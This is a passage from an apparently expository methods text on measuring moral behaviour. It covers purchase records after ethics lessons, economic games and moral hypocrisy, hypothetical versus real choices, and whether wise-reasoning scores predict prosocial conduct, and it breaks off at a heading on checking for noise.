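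The share of purchases with meat can also fall without students eating less meat. If a student buys ten burgers and ten meatless items one month, then ten burgers and thirteen meatless items the next, the share falls from 50% to 43%, but the number of burgers stays the same. This could happen at Riverside, where purchases without meat included flavored milk and large iced coffees. Researchers can check for this by also counting meat purchases per week, provided that students keep using their cards at the same rate.

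Cashiers at Occidental didn't distinguish salads with meat from those without, so Jalil and colleagues left the salad bar out of their meat and vegetarian categories. They also found that students who called themselves vegetarians occasionally bought meat. Without the receipts, a researcher would probably have recorded those students' meat consumption as zero.

Collecting such records raises a question of consent. Riverside students didn't know that researchers were examining their purchases in 2017, and nobody told them afterwards. The university's review board approved this, and codes replaced students' names. Schwitzgebel and colleagues argue that a cashier and anyone passing can see what a person buys for lunch, though they can't see three months of someone's lunches at once.

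Receipts also can't show why a student avoided meat. Students may have accepted Rachels's argument, been upset by the film or wanted to fit in with a teacher and classmates who disapproved of meat. Fitting in could also explain why lessons changed students when careers in ethics seem not to change professors, whose colleagues mostly eat as they always did. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias has suggested that professors may instead have made whatever changes philosophy inspires while they were still students.

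The result of the charity lesson is a reason not to generalize from meat to other topics. Students who had read Singer's case against luxuries were less likely than students who had discussed meat to say they would avoid spending large amounts on luxuries. They may have resented the argument, or realized for the first time how much it would require them to give up. The study did not measure what they gave to charity.

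## Using economic games to measure moral behavior

Economic games are tasks in which participants divide or risk money under fixed rules, usually without learning who the other players are. For example, to test whether a lesson on charity makes students more generous, a researcher can give each student $10 and let them share it with a stranger, rather than wait for them to donate. Researchers normally pay players according to their decisions, so the decisions are incentivized choices.

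### Four common tasks

In the *dictator game*, one player receives money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. Researchers usually interpret gifts as generosity or a preference for fair shares. *Moral hypocrisy in economic games* (Caviola and Faulmüller, 2014) cites a meta-analysis of 41,433 such decisions, in which players gave away 28% of the money on average.

In the *trust game*, the first player can send money to the second, and the researcher multiplies the amount sent. The second player then decides how much to send back. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, gave the first player £10 and tripled the amount sent. If Nadia, the first player, sends £6, the second player has £18, and if that player returns £9, Nadia finishes with £13. Researchers take the amount sent as a measure of trust and the amount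 returned as a measure of trustworthiness or willingness to repay a favor.

The *public goods game* measures cooperation. In Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's version, four players each have £10 and decide at the same time how much to put into a common fund. The researchers double the fund and split it equally among all four players, regardless of who contributed. Each £1 a player contributes therefore returns only 50p to that player, but it also gives 50p to each of the other three.

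| Contributions | Nadia earns | Each of the others earns |
|---|---|---|
| All four give £10 | £20 | £20 |
| Nadia gives nothing, the others give £10 | £25 | £15 |
| Nadia gives £10, the others give nothing | £5 | £15 |
| Nobody gives anything | £10 | £10 |

Nadia earns £5 more by giving nothing than by giving everything, whatever the others do. But each of the four earns twice as much if everyone gives everything as if nobody gives anything.

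The *die-roll test* measures honesty. Participants roll a die in private and report the number, knowing that some numbers pay more than others. Suppose a researcher pays $5 for a six and nothing for any other number, and 40% of a large group report a six. Only about 17% would have rolled one. If everyone who rolled a six said so, about 28% of the people who rolled something else lied.

The researcher can't tell which people lied, since 42% of those who claimed a six in this example really rolled one. The test therefore works well for comparing groups, such as students who have and haven't had an ethics lesson, but the researcher learns little about any one person unless that person rolls many times.

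### The case for games and the case against

Besides making generosity cost something, economic games present everyone with the same decision, while donation records depend partly on how much people earn and who asks them for money. Researchers also record the choice as it happens, so participants don't have to remember it later.

Popov and Thielmann (2024), in *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior*, point out another advantage of games. Researchers can work out from a game's structure which motives could affect players' choices. The recipient in a dictator game can't respond, so fear of retaliation can't explain a gift. In a public goods game, a player who contributes nothing may be selfish or may expect the others to contribute nothing. In data from more than 2,000 people, beliefs about others' helpfulness predicted choices in both games where players depended on what others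 would do. But concern for others' welfare predicted choices in only one of the two games where players could exploit someone.

The best-known criticisms come from the economists Levitt and List. As Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez summarize them, people in a laboratory know that researchers are watching, and their choices are unlikely to stay anonymous. The context affects what people do, and researchers can't fully control it. The stakes, the participants and the available options also differ from those in ordinary life, where a stranger rarely hands someone £10 and asks how much of it they would like to give to another stranger.

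Players may deal with this unfamiliarity by treating the game as something they know. In Detemple (2024), *Thoughts about the Dictator and Trust Game*, 600 Americans played both games and then described the everyday situation each one reminded them of. Some compared the dictator game to giving money to a beggar, others to tipping a waiter or sharing with friends. In the trust game, almost 30% of first players thought of something that involved no other person, such as a lottery ticket or the stock market. Detemple sorted the answers into broad categories, and for the dictator game, two randomly chosen players had an 84% chance of being in different ones. All the players had passed a test of the rules, so poor understanding doesn't explain the variety.

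How players interpret a game can affect how well their choices predict their conduct elsewhere. If one player gives $3 out of kindness and another because people ought to tip, we shouldn't expect the same behavior from both in other situations. Detemple found that choices in the games were more closely related to conduct outside them among players who interpreted the games as economists do, for instance by seeing the dictator game as charity. However, players reported the outside conduct themselves, so this is not evidence about observed behavior outside the games.

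### Looking fair without paying for it

Small changes to the dictator game suggest that some people give because someone expects them to. In one version that Caviola and Faulmüller describe, players decided how to split $10 and then received an unexpected offer to leave with $9 instead, without the recipient ever learning about the game. Someone who cared only about money would keep the full $10, and someone who cared about the recipient would share it. Leaving with $9 makes sense mainly for a person who wants to keep the money without disappointing anyone. In two experiments, 28% and 43% of players took the offer.

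The range of options also affects what people do. When players with $10 could give up to $5 to someone who had $5, they gave $1.33 on average. When they could give or take up to $5, they took $2.48 on average. Giving nothing, which may look mean in the first game, may look restrained in the second because the player could have taken money.

Other players chose between $5 and $6 for themselves, without knowing which choice would leave a second player with $5 and which with $1. They could find out for free, but only half did. The rest avoided learning whether they were harming the second player and took the $6.

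The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues studied the same motive without a money game. In their experiments, people assigned two tasks, one clearly better than the other, to themselves and another participant, and could flip a coin to decide. Those who flipped the coin took the better task far more than half the time, so some of them must have ignored the result or interpreted it in their own favor. As with the die-roll test, no one can say which of them did. People behaved more fairly when they sat facing a mirror, presumably because it made the gap between their standards and their conduct harder to overlook.

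Batson called this *moral hypocrisy*, the wish to appear moral, even to oneself, without making the sacrifices that being moral requires. The people who flipped the coin evidently knew which procedure was fair. A researcher who counted coin flips would have concluded that they also acted on that knowledge, and only the final assignments showed otherwise.

Caviola and Faulmüller conclude that many people share because others expect them to, rather than because they want a fair outcome. The experiments support this for some players but don't show how many people would share if nobody expected it. The players who turned down the $9, for example, included people who wanted to share and people who were content to keep $10 openly. Studies of ethics teaching should still take this possibility seriously. If students give more after a lesson on charity, the lesson may have made them more generous,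 or only more anxious to look generous to a researcher studying ethics.

### Imagined choices and real ones

Imagined choices cost less to study than real ones, and for many moral dilemmas they are the only ethical option. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) tested how closely imagined choices resemble real ones. They gave each of 20 people £20 and told them that another volunteer was about to receive a series of painful electric shocks. In each of 20 rounds, participants could pay up to £1 to weaken the shock, and the full £1 prevented it. After each decision, they watched the volunteer's hand on what they believed was a live video. The volunteer was in fact working with the researchers, who had filmed the shocks beforehand. At the end, a random draw could multiply participants' remaining money by up to ten.

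Participants who faced the real choice kept an average of £12.52 of their £20, and every one of them kept something. Another 26 people only read a description of the situation and said what they would do. Their answers would have left them with an average of £1.53. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74% predicted the opposite, that participants would do less harm when the choice was real.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers asked the question. People with real money made 20 separate decisions and could compromise in each, while the written version asked a different group whether they would spend their £20 to prevent every shock or keep the money. The average and spread of the written answers are exactly what you would get if two of the 26 people kept all £20 and the other 24 kept nothing. Someone who would have paid £7 had no obvious way to say so. In a second study, FeldmanHall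 and colleagues gave people progressively more information about the situation, and their imagined choices moved closer to the real ones.

FeldmanHall and colleagues regard answers to short moral scenarios as a rough guide to people's moral knowledge. If they are right, nearly everyone who read the description knew that they should spare the volunteer. But different people made the real choices, so the experiment can't show whether those who gave the kindest answers would have acted most kindly.

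*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save five, with their behavior in a staged dilemma. Participants could let five mice receive a painful shock or press a button to send it to one mouse instead, though no mouse was actually shocked. Participants' hypothetical answers did not predict whether they pressed the button.

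Imagined choices seem to work better for simple decisions about money. In *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games*, Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie (2016) had 304 people divide an imaginary $10 in three versions of the dictator game, and they gave away $4.70 on average. Another 256 people divided ten points, each worth 10 real cents, and gave away about 3.4. In the basic version of the game, the correlation between gifts and agreeableness, a personality trait that includes kindness and politeness, was almost the same for both groups (.20 with imaginary money, .19 with real money). Imaginary money apparently made people look more generous but had little effect on which kind of person gave more.

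Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe*, reached a similar conclusion with 1,932 students in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States. They tested the Global Preference Survey, a questionnaire about traits such as trust, patience and altruism. Its designers had chosen questions largely because the answers predicted the choices German students made for real money. Some questions ask people to rate themselves, and others describe a game and ask what they would do.

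Students' choices in imagined games generally predicted their real choices better than their self-ratings did. Choices in an imagined trust game, together with the student's country, explained 23% of the variance in the amount students actually sent, compared with 6% for the best self-rating. However, a general statement about being willing to donate predicted real gifts to charity as well as an imagined donation did. Students answered each set of survey questions a week before or after playing the matching game, so some may have tried to be consistent with what they remembered.

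### How far games agree with questionnaires

In the same five countries and Germany, self-ratings on the Global Preference Survey correlated with the matching choices made for real money at .28 for altruism, .23 for returning favors, .20 for trust and .15 for punishing unfairness. Each self-rating therefore explained at most about 8% of the variance in the matching choice.

Researchers can use a *multitrait-multimethod design* to find out whether such figures reflect the trait or only the method. This design measures each of several traits with more than one method. Suppose a questionnaire and a game both measure generosity and courage. If they work as intended, people who score high on generosity in the questionnaire should also do so in the game. This correlation should be stronger than the one between generosity and courage within the questionnaire. If it is weaker, the questionnaire scores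 may depend more on how people answer questionnaires than on how generous or brave they are.

In *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report*, Binder, Schultze and colleagues (2026) used this design with 1,843 Americans and Germans. Their questionnaire asked about giving help, punishing people who take advantage of a group, and *moral courage*, meaning standing up to powerful people who act wrongly. They matched each trait to at least one game. One was the *ultimatum game*, in which a player can reject an unfair offer and leave both with nothing.

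| Trait | Choice in the game | Correlation between questionnaire and game |
|---|---|---|
| Giving help | Gift in the dictator game | .27 |
| Moral courage | Sending a message of protest to a player who had taken others' money, at the risk of losing one's own payment | .24 |
| Punishing unfair people | Smallest offer a player would accept in the ultimatum game | .19 |
| Punishing unfair people | Paying to punish a low contributor in a public goods game | Below .20 |

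The correlation for giving help is large enough to matter in a group, though it may seem small. In Binder and colleagues' statistical model, the chance of giving anything rose from about 77% for someone with an average helpfulness score to about 94% for someone one standard deviation above average. Moral courage scores didn't predict gifts, and helpfulness scores didn't predict protest messages, so the questionnaire distinguished between the two traits.

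The questionnaire scores correlated more strongly with one another than with the games. Helpfulness and moral courage correlated at .60, and moral courage and punishment at .63. Both figures are corrected for some of the random error, which raises them, but the raw scores showed the same pattern. Helpful people may really be braver than others, but measuring all three by questionnaire probably also inflated the correlations.

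The games in this study were also less realistic than they appear in the table. Only 743 of the players received money that depended on their choices, so most participants were making hypothetical choices. In half of the studies, participants were told that the other players were fictitious.

### How stable choices in games are

People's choices in a game can't correlate strongly with other measures if those choices change each time they play. Binder and colleagues cite *retest reliabilities*, correlations between the same people's choices on two occasions, of .57 to .63 over six weeks and .36 over 124 days. If choices followed a bell curve, a correlation of .36 would mean that someone in the more generous half of a group had a 62% chance of being in that half four months later, compared with 50% by chance.

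Some of this instability appears within a single sitting. In *Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation*, Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues (2025) had a representative sample of 1,950 Americans make similar choices twice in one survey. The amounts they gave in two dictator games correlated at .56, compared with .73 for two answers to the same question about altruism. But the correlation between gifts was .80 among online workers and .86 among students at the California Institute of Technology. Researchers therefore can't assume that a game is as reliable in the general population as in a sample of students.

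Chapman and colleagues corrected for unreliable measurement, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. Even then, self-ratings and paid choices correlated at no more than about .35 for any of the six traits they studied, so the two kinds of measure seem to capture partly different things.

### How far games predict conduct outside the laboratory

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez compared games with both questionnaires and observed behavior. They recruited 363 people, mostly current and former London students, for three sessions in one week. In the first session, participants reported how often they had done 20 kinds of helpful acts, such as giving money to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. In the second, they played dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. The third appeared to be about choosing consumer products.

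As participants left the third session, a research assistant asked each of them for help. Depending on the day, the assistant asked them to carry boxes, lend a phone, or give money to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory. The researchers had just paid everyone £30 in notes and small coins, so everyone had change to give. In all, 88% carried the boxes and 70% lent their phones, while between a third and three-fifths gave money, depending on the cause.

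Choices in the games were fairly consistent with one another but predicted little else. None correlated with the self-reports at more than .20. Of 48 correlations between choices in games and helping outside the laboratory, only one was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. The journal version, *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (2019), reached the same conclusion and added a meta-analysis of earlier research. Many of these studies had found some link between a game and behavior outside the laboratory, but most had examined one game and one behavior, and journals tend to favor positive results.

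Each request went to between 44 and 73 people, so the study would usually have missed a correlation of .2 with any single request. The three requests for money together covered about 180 people, which gave the study about a three in four chance of detecting a correlation of .2 and a very high chance of detecting one of .3. No choice in a game was significantly related to these donations, so a moderately strong link between games and donations like these is unlikely, but a weak one remains possible.

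The requests were imperfect measures too. How someone responds to a single request is as unreliable a sign of their habits as a single missed email. Participants who refused also had to do so to the assistant's face, while in the games they made their choices anonymously on a computer.

### Which measure is wrong?

When a questionnaire and a game disagree, the questionnaire is not necessarily the worse measure, even though people can answer it generously without giving anything up. In data from Kosfeld and colleagues, students who rated themselves as altruistic also reported doing more for the environment, but their gifts to charity in the game did not show the same link. Altruism may lead people to protect the environment, in which case the questionnaire may measure altruism better than the game does. Or altruism may play no part, and students who want to look good may claim both altruism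 and concern for the environment. The data fit both explanations because students reported their own environmental behavior.

Games may also measure something narrower than generosity, such as politeness. In a dictator game, a researcher gives someone unearned money and asks how much of it they will share. Polite people may share it even if they seldom go out of their way for anyone. Zhao and colleagues tested this by dividing agreeableness into politeness, which includes respecting others and following social norms, and compassion, or emotional concern for others. They conclude that politeness, but not compassion, was uniquely related to sharing across their games.

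The evidence that politeness predicts giving better than compassion does is weaker than the conclusion suggests. In the basic dictator game with real money, giving correlated equally with politeness and compassion (.17 for each). A difference appeared only when the researchers tried to separate the two traits statistically, which is difficult because polite people also tend to be compassionate. In the group with imaginary money, it appeared only after the researchers also took gender into account, and even then compassion had nearly as strong an effect. Politeness is a plausible explanation for some giving, but these results don't rule out compassion.

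To find out whether self-ratings or economic games measure moral behavior better, researchers would have to compare both with an independent record of behavior, such as a charity's donation receipts. Using another questionnaire for the comparison would favor the self-ratings, because it would also rely on what participants say about themselves.

### When to use a game

Games are most useful for comparing large groups in the same situation, especially when researchers can randomly choose who gets a lesson. They are also useful for studying the particular behavior they involve, such as whether people lie for money when nobody can catch them. They are a poor way to judge how good an individual is, or to test whether people with higher scores for moral or wise reasoning behave better in general.

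A researcher who needs to compare individuals should use several games or rounds and average the results. Any questionnaire should come at least a week before or after the games, so that people are less likely to match their answers to their choices. In trust and public goods games, asking players what they expect others to do also helps, because a player who gives little may be pessimistic about others rather than selfish.

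Players should have to answer questions about the rules before they start, but explain what the game reminded them of only afterwards, because people in Detemple's pilot study behaved more generously when they had to think about what it reminded them of before choosing.

Most importantly, researchers should compare the results with behavior outside the game. To test a lesson on charity, they could let students divide real money between themselves and a charity, then ask the charity how many students from each group donated over the following year.

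## Testing whether wise-reasoning scores predict conduct

Wisdom research often relies on people's own reports of both how wisely they think and how well they behave. *Wise reasoning* combines intellectual humility, attention to other viewpoints and to change, and a search for compromise. It seems more likely to improve conduct than knowledge of ethical theory does, because someone who habitually considers other people's interests is already closer to acting on them.

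### Three ways of measuring wisdom

The easiest method is to ask people what they are like in general. The Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale does this with 40 statements, such as "I have overcome many painful events in my life". People agree or disagree with each, and the total is their wisdom score.

Brienza, Kung and colleagues (2018) introduced the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale in *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance*. To complete it, people recall one recent conflict and rate how much they used each of 21 ways of thinking during it.

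Other researchers score how people perform on a task. *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2023) describes the Berlin Wisdom Paradigm, in which people think aloud about a hard problem, such as how to respond to a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. Trained raters score the answers on five criteria, including knowledge of life, tolerance of different values and handling of uncertainty. Someone who simply forbids the marriage would score lower than someone who asks about the girl's circumstances and culture.

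People who score as wise by one of these methods often do not by another. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (Glück and Weststrate, 2022) reports that correlations between wisdom measures seldom exceed .30, even between measures of the same type. Two scales of general self-description correlated at .26 in one study, and two tests scored by trained raters correlated at .27 in another. A researcher who finds that people with higher wisdom scores behave better might therefore have found no such link with a different test.

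Glück and Weststrate blame the tests more than the definitions of wisdom. When raters judged interviews about people's own hardships by four definitions of wisdom, the sets of ratings correlated at about .70 to .80. However, raters may have given high marks on everything to anyone who told their story thoughtfully.

### One recalled conflict, item by item

Suppose Nadia lent her car to her friend Leo, and it came back with a dent that he says was already there. The researcher first asks her what day of the week and time of day the conflict began, where she was and what she was doing. She then writes down what she thought. These questions are meant to help her remember the event, so that she doesn't answer from her general picture of herself.

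She then rates what she did at the time, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). The list below shortens the items that Grossmann, Brienza and Bobocel (2017) used in *Wise Deliberation Sustains Cooperation* and omits an extra item that they had kept by accident.

| Aspect | Nadia's ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Other perspectives | Put herself in Leo's shoes 4; told him what they might have in common 2; tried to take his perspective 4; got his opinion before deciding 3 | 3.25 |
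| Change | Looked for different solutions 3; considered alternatives 3; expected several possible outcomes 4; thought events could unfold in many ways 4 | 3.5 |
| Intellectual humility | Checked whether she was wrong 2; checked whether Leo was right 2; looked for unusual circumstances 1; allowed for facts she didn't have 3 | 2.0 |
| Compromise | Tried to accommodate them both 4; sought a solution to satisfy both 4; considered a compromise first 3; thought it important to settle the matter 5; tried to foresee how it might be settled 4 | 4.0 |
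| Outsider's view | Wondered what she would think as an onlooker 1; tried to see it as an uninvolved person 2; asked what onlookers might feel 1; considered whether an outsider might disagree with her 2 | 1.5 |

Her score is the average of the five rows, 2.85. Nadia wanted to stay friends with Leo, so she worked hard to reach a settlement, but she hardly considered that the dent might be older than she thought.

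She might have scored differently on another quarrel. Brienza and colleagues found that people reported wiser reasoning about conflicts with friends than about conflicts at work. When 290 people took the scale again at least two years later, their two scores correlated at .48. A score based on one conflict therefore gives some information about how a person usually reasons, but not much.

The score also doesn't measure how the quarrel ended, and it doesn't include Leo's account. Nadia would get 2.85 whether she split the repair bill with him or told all their friends that he was a liar.

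### Modest answers and generous ones

Suppose Leo spent as little time as Nadia wondering whether he was wrong. She remembers how briefly she considered it and gives herself a 2. He feels he was open-minded throughout and gives himself a 5. Leo gets the higher wisdom score on that item, although Nadia better understands how she thinks.

Glück and Weststrate see an inherent problem with self-report scales of wisdom. Wise people may be more aware of their own weaknesses and blind spots, and so describe themselves less favorably than unwise people do. They also object that general questions cover typical behavior, but people need wisdom most in rare and difficult situations.

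Brienza and colleagues tested whether asking about one conflict reduces the distortion. They measured *impression management* with statements such as "I never cover up my mistakes", and counted extreme agreement as a sign that someone was trying to look good. They measured self-deception with statements such as "I never regret my decisions". People also rated how prone they and the average American were to self-serving bias. Those who rated themselves much less prone had a large *bias blind spot*.

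| Correlation with | Self-deception | Impression management | Bias blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situated Wise Reasoning Scale | −.05 | .07 | −.01 |
| Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale | .17 | .22 | .25 |
| Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale | .36 | .40 | .18 |
| Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory | .23 | .24 | .19 |
| Situated items reworded as general habits | .17 | .30 | Not measured |

The last row suggests that asking about a recalled event reduces flattering answers, since people gave more of them when similar items referred to their habits. But the comparison is imperfect because Canadian students answered the reworded items and shorter bias tests, while American online workers answered the original scale. A person who really doesn't cover up mistakes will also score high on impression management, so some of the correlations for the general scales may reflect honest answers from good people.

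A self-report can also be inaccurate without being flattering. Brienza and colleagues had about 200 people read a summary of the 2014 conflict over Crimea and write about how it might unfold and what should be done. The participants then rated how wisely they had reasoned, and trained raters scored the texts. The two were related, but the self-ratings explained only about 3% of the variance in the raters' scores. Brienza and colleagues point out that self-ratings and observers' ratings agree about as well for other traits. But the participants were rating reasoning they had written down minutes earlier, which should be easier than recalling a quarrel from months ago.

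Glück and Weststrate doubt that raters' high scores for laboratory answers show how someone would act when angry or frightened, because people reason more wisely about a problem when they imagine it happening to someone else. They think the situated scale comes closer to real life. Researchers can also check whether a test identifies people whom others consider wise. In *How to measure wisdom*, Glück, König and colleagues (2013) included 47 people nominated as wise when they compared four established measures. But nominations depend on reputation, as colleagues' opinions do.

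None of these checks shows whether high scorers behave better. Glück and Weststrate are surprised that so little research has examined how wise people deal with difficult situations in real life.

### Ten seconds of thought in a public goods game

Grossmann and colleagues tested whether wise reasoning affects cooperation when people have time to think. In their first study, 634 American online workers completed the situated scale and played a public goods game in groups of four, with 40 cents each. The researchers told some players to decide within ten seconds, told others to think for at least ten, and gave the rest no instruction about time.

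Among low scorers (one standard deviation below the average), instructions to deliberate tended to lower giving. The *p*-value was .051, meaning that if the instructions had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 5% of the time. Among high scorers (one standard deviation above the average), giving rose slightly, but this could easily be chance (*p* = .177). The difference between the two changes is statistically significant (*p* = .019), although neither change is significant by itself at the usual cutoff of .05. This is evidence that the effect of deliberation depends on how wisely people say they reason.

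High scorers were no more generous when they decided spontaneously. The study's supplement lists the correlation between each of the five aspects of wise reasoning and the amount given.

| Instruction | Players | Correlations with giving |
|---|---|---|
| Decide within ten seconds | 169 | −.02 to .13 |
| None | 265 | −.06 to .03 |
| Think for at least ten seconds | 200 | .10 to .19 |

Wise reasoning was significantly linked to giving only among players who had to wait, and among them no aspect of it explained more than 4% of the variance. A researcher who used only the ordinary version of the game, with no instruction about time, would have concluded that wise reasoning was unrelated to cooperation.

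Grossmann and colleagues conclude that wise reasoning sustains cooperation while people deliberate, but their data on players who chose their own pace support a weaker claim. Among both high and low scorers in that group, those who took longer gave less, though the decline was less than half as steep among high scorers.

Two further studies tested the outsider's view without using wise-reasoning scores. In one, players thought about the game in the first person or in the third, as if they were someone else. In the other, a banner above the survey contained either the phrase "bird's-eye view" or "here and now". Slower players gave less when they thought from their own viewpoint, but not when they thought from an observer's. But people who take longer may differ in other ways, and in the banner study, telling people to wait had no significant direct effect on giving. The amounts were also tiny,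 and Grossmann and colleagues acknowledge that many workers on the site know such games well.

### A €100 choice in nine countries

In *Wisdom and Prosocial Behavior* (2024), Andor, Grossmann and colleagues surveyed 13,500 people in nine European countries. Each person had a one in a hundred chance of winning €100 and decided in advance how much of it to give to atmosfair, a charity raising money for small solar grids in villages without electricity. Winners received the rest in vouchers. The choice had real consequences, but promising the full €100 cost a participant only €1 on average.

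Participants also reported seven kinds of conduct, such as giving blood, voting and following pandemic rules. The researchers randomly assigned three-fifths of them to a ten-item version of the situated scale, but could score only 3,527, fewer than half of those assigned. Most of those they could not score did not remember a difficult situation with a friend or relative in the past six months. If wise people settle disagreements before they become memorable, some of the wisest participants may not have been scored.

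Another scale had 15 items about how people had thought while deciding on the donation. The table shows how much of the variance each score explained after the researchers allowed for gender, age, education and income. The last column shows how much those four characteristics together explained in the analysis of recalled conflicts.

| Conduct | Wisdom in a recalled conflict | Wisdom in the donation decision | Gender, age, education and income |
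|---|---|---|---|
| Donation from the €100 | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Gave to charity last year | 1.3% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Amount given last year | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Gave blood in the past ten years | 0.8% | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| Followed pandemic rules | 4.5% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Voted in the last national election | 0.3% | 0.2% | 5.1% |
| Volunteers regularly | 2.3% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Belongs to an environmental group | 2.5% | 1.8% | 1.5% |

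All the associations are positive and statistically significant, though significance is easy to reach with thousands of participants. Andor and colleagues describe wisdom as contributing as much as the four background characteristics combined. In the table, recalled-conflict wisdom explains more than those characteristics for three kinds of conduct and less for the other five, with the widest gaps for voting and the amount given to charity.

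An explained variance of 0.6% corresponds to a correlation of about .08. If scores and donations followed bell curves, someone in the half of the sample with higher wisdom scores would have about a 52% chance of being in the half that donated more, compared with 50% if scores and donations were unrelated.

The donation scale's 1.6% deserves less weight because people answered the scale just after donating, so their choice may have shaped their answers. Someone who has promised €60 has a reason to say they thought about the villagers, and someone who has kept everything may not want to claim they weighed the broad effects of giving. The link was also steep among low scorers and nearly flat among high scorers, so the scale may mostly separate people who gave the decision some thought from people who gave it none.

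Andor and colleagues also tried to change how people thought just before the donation decision. They asked some participants to imagine a village without electricity from an observer's viewpoint, and others only to reflect on what they had read. The observer prompts slightly raised scores on the donation scale but didn't raise donations. Andor and colleagues infer that the link with generosity comes from a stable trait that brief prompts can't alter.

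The experiment was too weak to establish this. Judging from the published test statistic, the prompts raised scores by only about 0.07 standard deviations. Even if wise thinking caused the entire association with donations, such a change would increase donations by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation, too little to detect even in this sample. The study's registration, Andor (2021), *Wise Reasoning and Prosocial Behavior*, gives its aim as finding out whether wise reasoning promotes prosocial behavior. The researchers had planned to use the prompts to estimate that effect but abandoned the analysis.

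The study appeared as a working paper and later as a revised preprint, *Wisdom to give*, which renames the trait "perspectival metacognition". Exploratory analyses in the preprint suggest that the trait is more strongly linked to good conduct among people with more income and education, and among those who feel more connected to strangers. If that holds up, reasoning well may help mainly when people have the means to act on it.

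### How far shared-method inflation explains the results

The recalled-conflict score and the seven reports of conduct come from the same people in the same survey, so shared-method inflation could strengthen the associations between them. Wisdom would then appear to predict self-reported conduct better than it predicts the €100 choice, which participants made rather than described.

The figures only partly fit this prediction. Links with pandemic rules, environmental groups and volunteering are about four to seven times as large as the link with the donation. But the figures for blood donation and the amount given to charity are barely higher than 0.6%, and the figure for voting is half that, even though people like to claim that they vote.

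Andor and colleagues argue that questions about voting or giving blood are hard to answer with a half-truth, so a false answer requires an outright lie. That might explain why people exaggerate less on these questions, though clear questions also get false answers, as when philosophers claimed membership of a society they didn't belong to. Another possibility is that voting depends mostly on things other than wisdom, such as age and education.

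The result for pandemic rules may be unusually high for reasons specific to the survey. People rated how often they had followed four rules, from never to always. This format is closer to that of the wisdom scale than a yes-or-no question is, and an average of four answers is more reliable than a single answer. The researchers also gave a disagreement about COVID policies as an example when they asked people to recall a difficult situation, so some participants probably described their conduct in the pandemic on both measures.

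Some evidence suggests that inflated self-ratings don't explain all the associations. The associations remained after the researchers controlled for people's answers about trust, individualism and other traits, except for the link between voting and wise-reasoning scores for recalled conflicts, which fell just short of significance. If a general habit of choosing high ratings had produced all the associations, this adjustment should have weakened them considerably. Also, in the small link between wise reasoning and the donation, only the wise-reasoning score was self-reported.

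The gap between 0.6% and 2.5% also doesn't measure the amount of inflation, because a real effect of wisdom could be harder to detect in the donation. The donation was one unusual choice about one charity, while volunteering is a continuing habit. Separating these explanations would require both a self-report and a record of the same conduct.

Other research on wisdom shows a similar pattern. *Wisdom and value orientations* compared six wisdom measures with people's answers about their values. One self-report scale had six significant correlations with values and another had five, while three measures based on open-ended answers had only one in total. Inflated self-reports would produce this kind of gap, although some of the missing correlations lost significance only after a correction for the number of tests.

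### What a convincing test would need

Reviews of the field can't settle whether wiser people behave better. Dong and colleagues' meta-analysis combined three decades of results on how wisdom relates to age, intelligence, personality, social desirability and well-being, but it did not cover conduct. Grossmann and Weststrate, in *Navigating the Unknown*, describe how research has shifted from rare wise people and desirable outcomes toward the processes behind sound judgment. Researchers still need to test whether those processes lead to better conduct.

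Newer work also considers whether wisdom affects how people use their other strengths. *Can wisdom guide intelligence and creativity toward prosocial ends?* (2026) describes the existing evidence for this as limited and inconsistent. Dolan (2026) reports in *New psychology research reveals that wisdom acts as a moral compass* that the researchers found wisdom helps direct creativity toward benefiting others.

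A better test would measure wise reasoning before the conduct it is meant to predict, preferably weeks before and with more than one method. Asking people about several past conflicts would give a steadier score than asking about one. The University of Waterloo's *New Publication in European Review of Social Psychology* summarizes a review that emphasizes that humility and perspective-taking change with experience, so the conflicts should be spread over time. Trained raters could also score answers to other problems, so that the result doesn't depend entirely on how people describe themselves.

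The sample also has to be large. Detecting a correlation of .08 with 80% probability takes about 1,300 people. To test whether wise reasoning causes good conduct, researchers would need to train a randomly chosen group, for example by having people keep a diary in which they describe their day as an outside observer would. Even if the training raised wisdom by half a standard deviation and the whole link with donations was causal, researchers would need about 10,000 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting the effect on a single €100 choice. They would do better to choose conduct that wisdom should affect more strongly.

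Donations are a doubtful choice for another reason. Andor and colleagues themselves say that wisdom is not a form of altruism, and they wouldn't necessarily expect wise people to give more in a bare dictator game. One item on their donation scale credits people for admitting they don't know whether the project is worth supporting. Someone who takes that doubt seriously may reasonably keep the money or give it to a charity they know better.

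Disputes would be a fairer test, because they call for the kind of thinking the situated scale describes. Researchers could recruit people about to enter mediation over a separation or a workplace conflict and measure their wise reasoning beforehand. Observers who don't know the scores could then record whether each person listens, makes offers and keeps agreements. Glück and Weststrate argue that behavior can be wise even when it fails, since some situations can't be resolved well. The observers should therefore score how people act, not only whether they reach a settlement. Researchers should also ask the other party how the participant treated them.

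## Working out why the measures disagree

Even in a well-designed study, factors other than hypocrisy can weaken the correlation between what people say about their conduct and what observers see. Random error can do this when everyone is sincere, and so can a question that doesn't fit the conduct or exaggeration that differs from person to person. A reader should check these explanations first, because the published figures are often enough to do so, while evidence about motives usually requires a new study.

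### Check for noise

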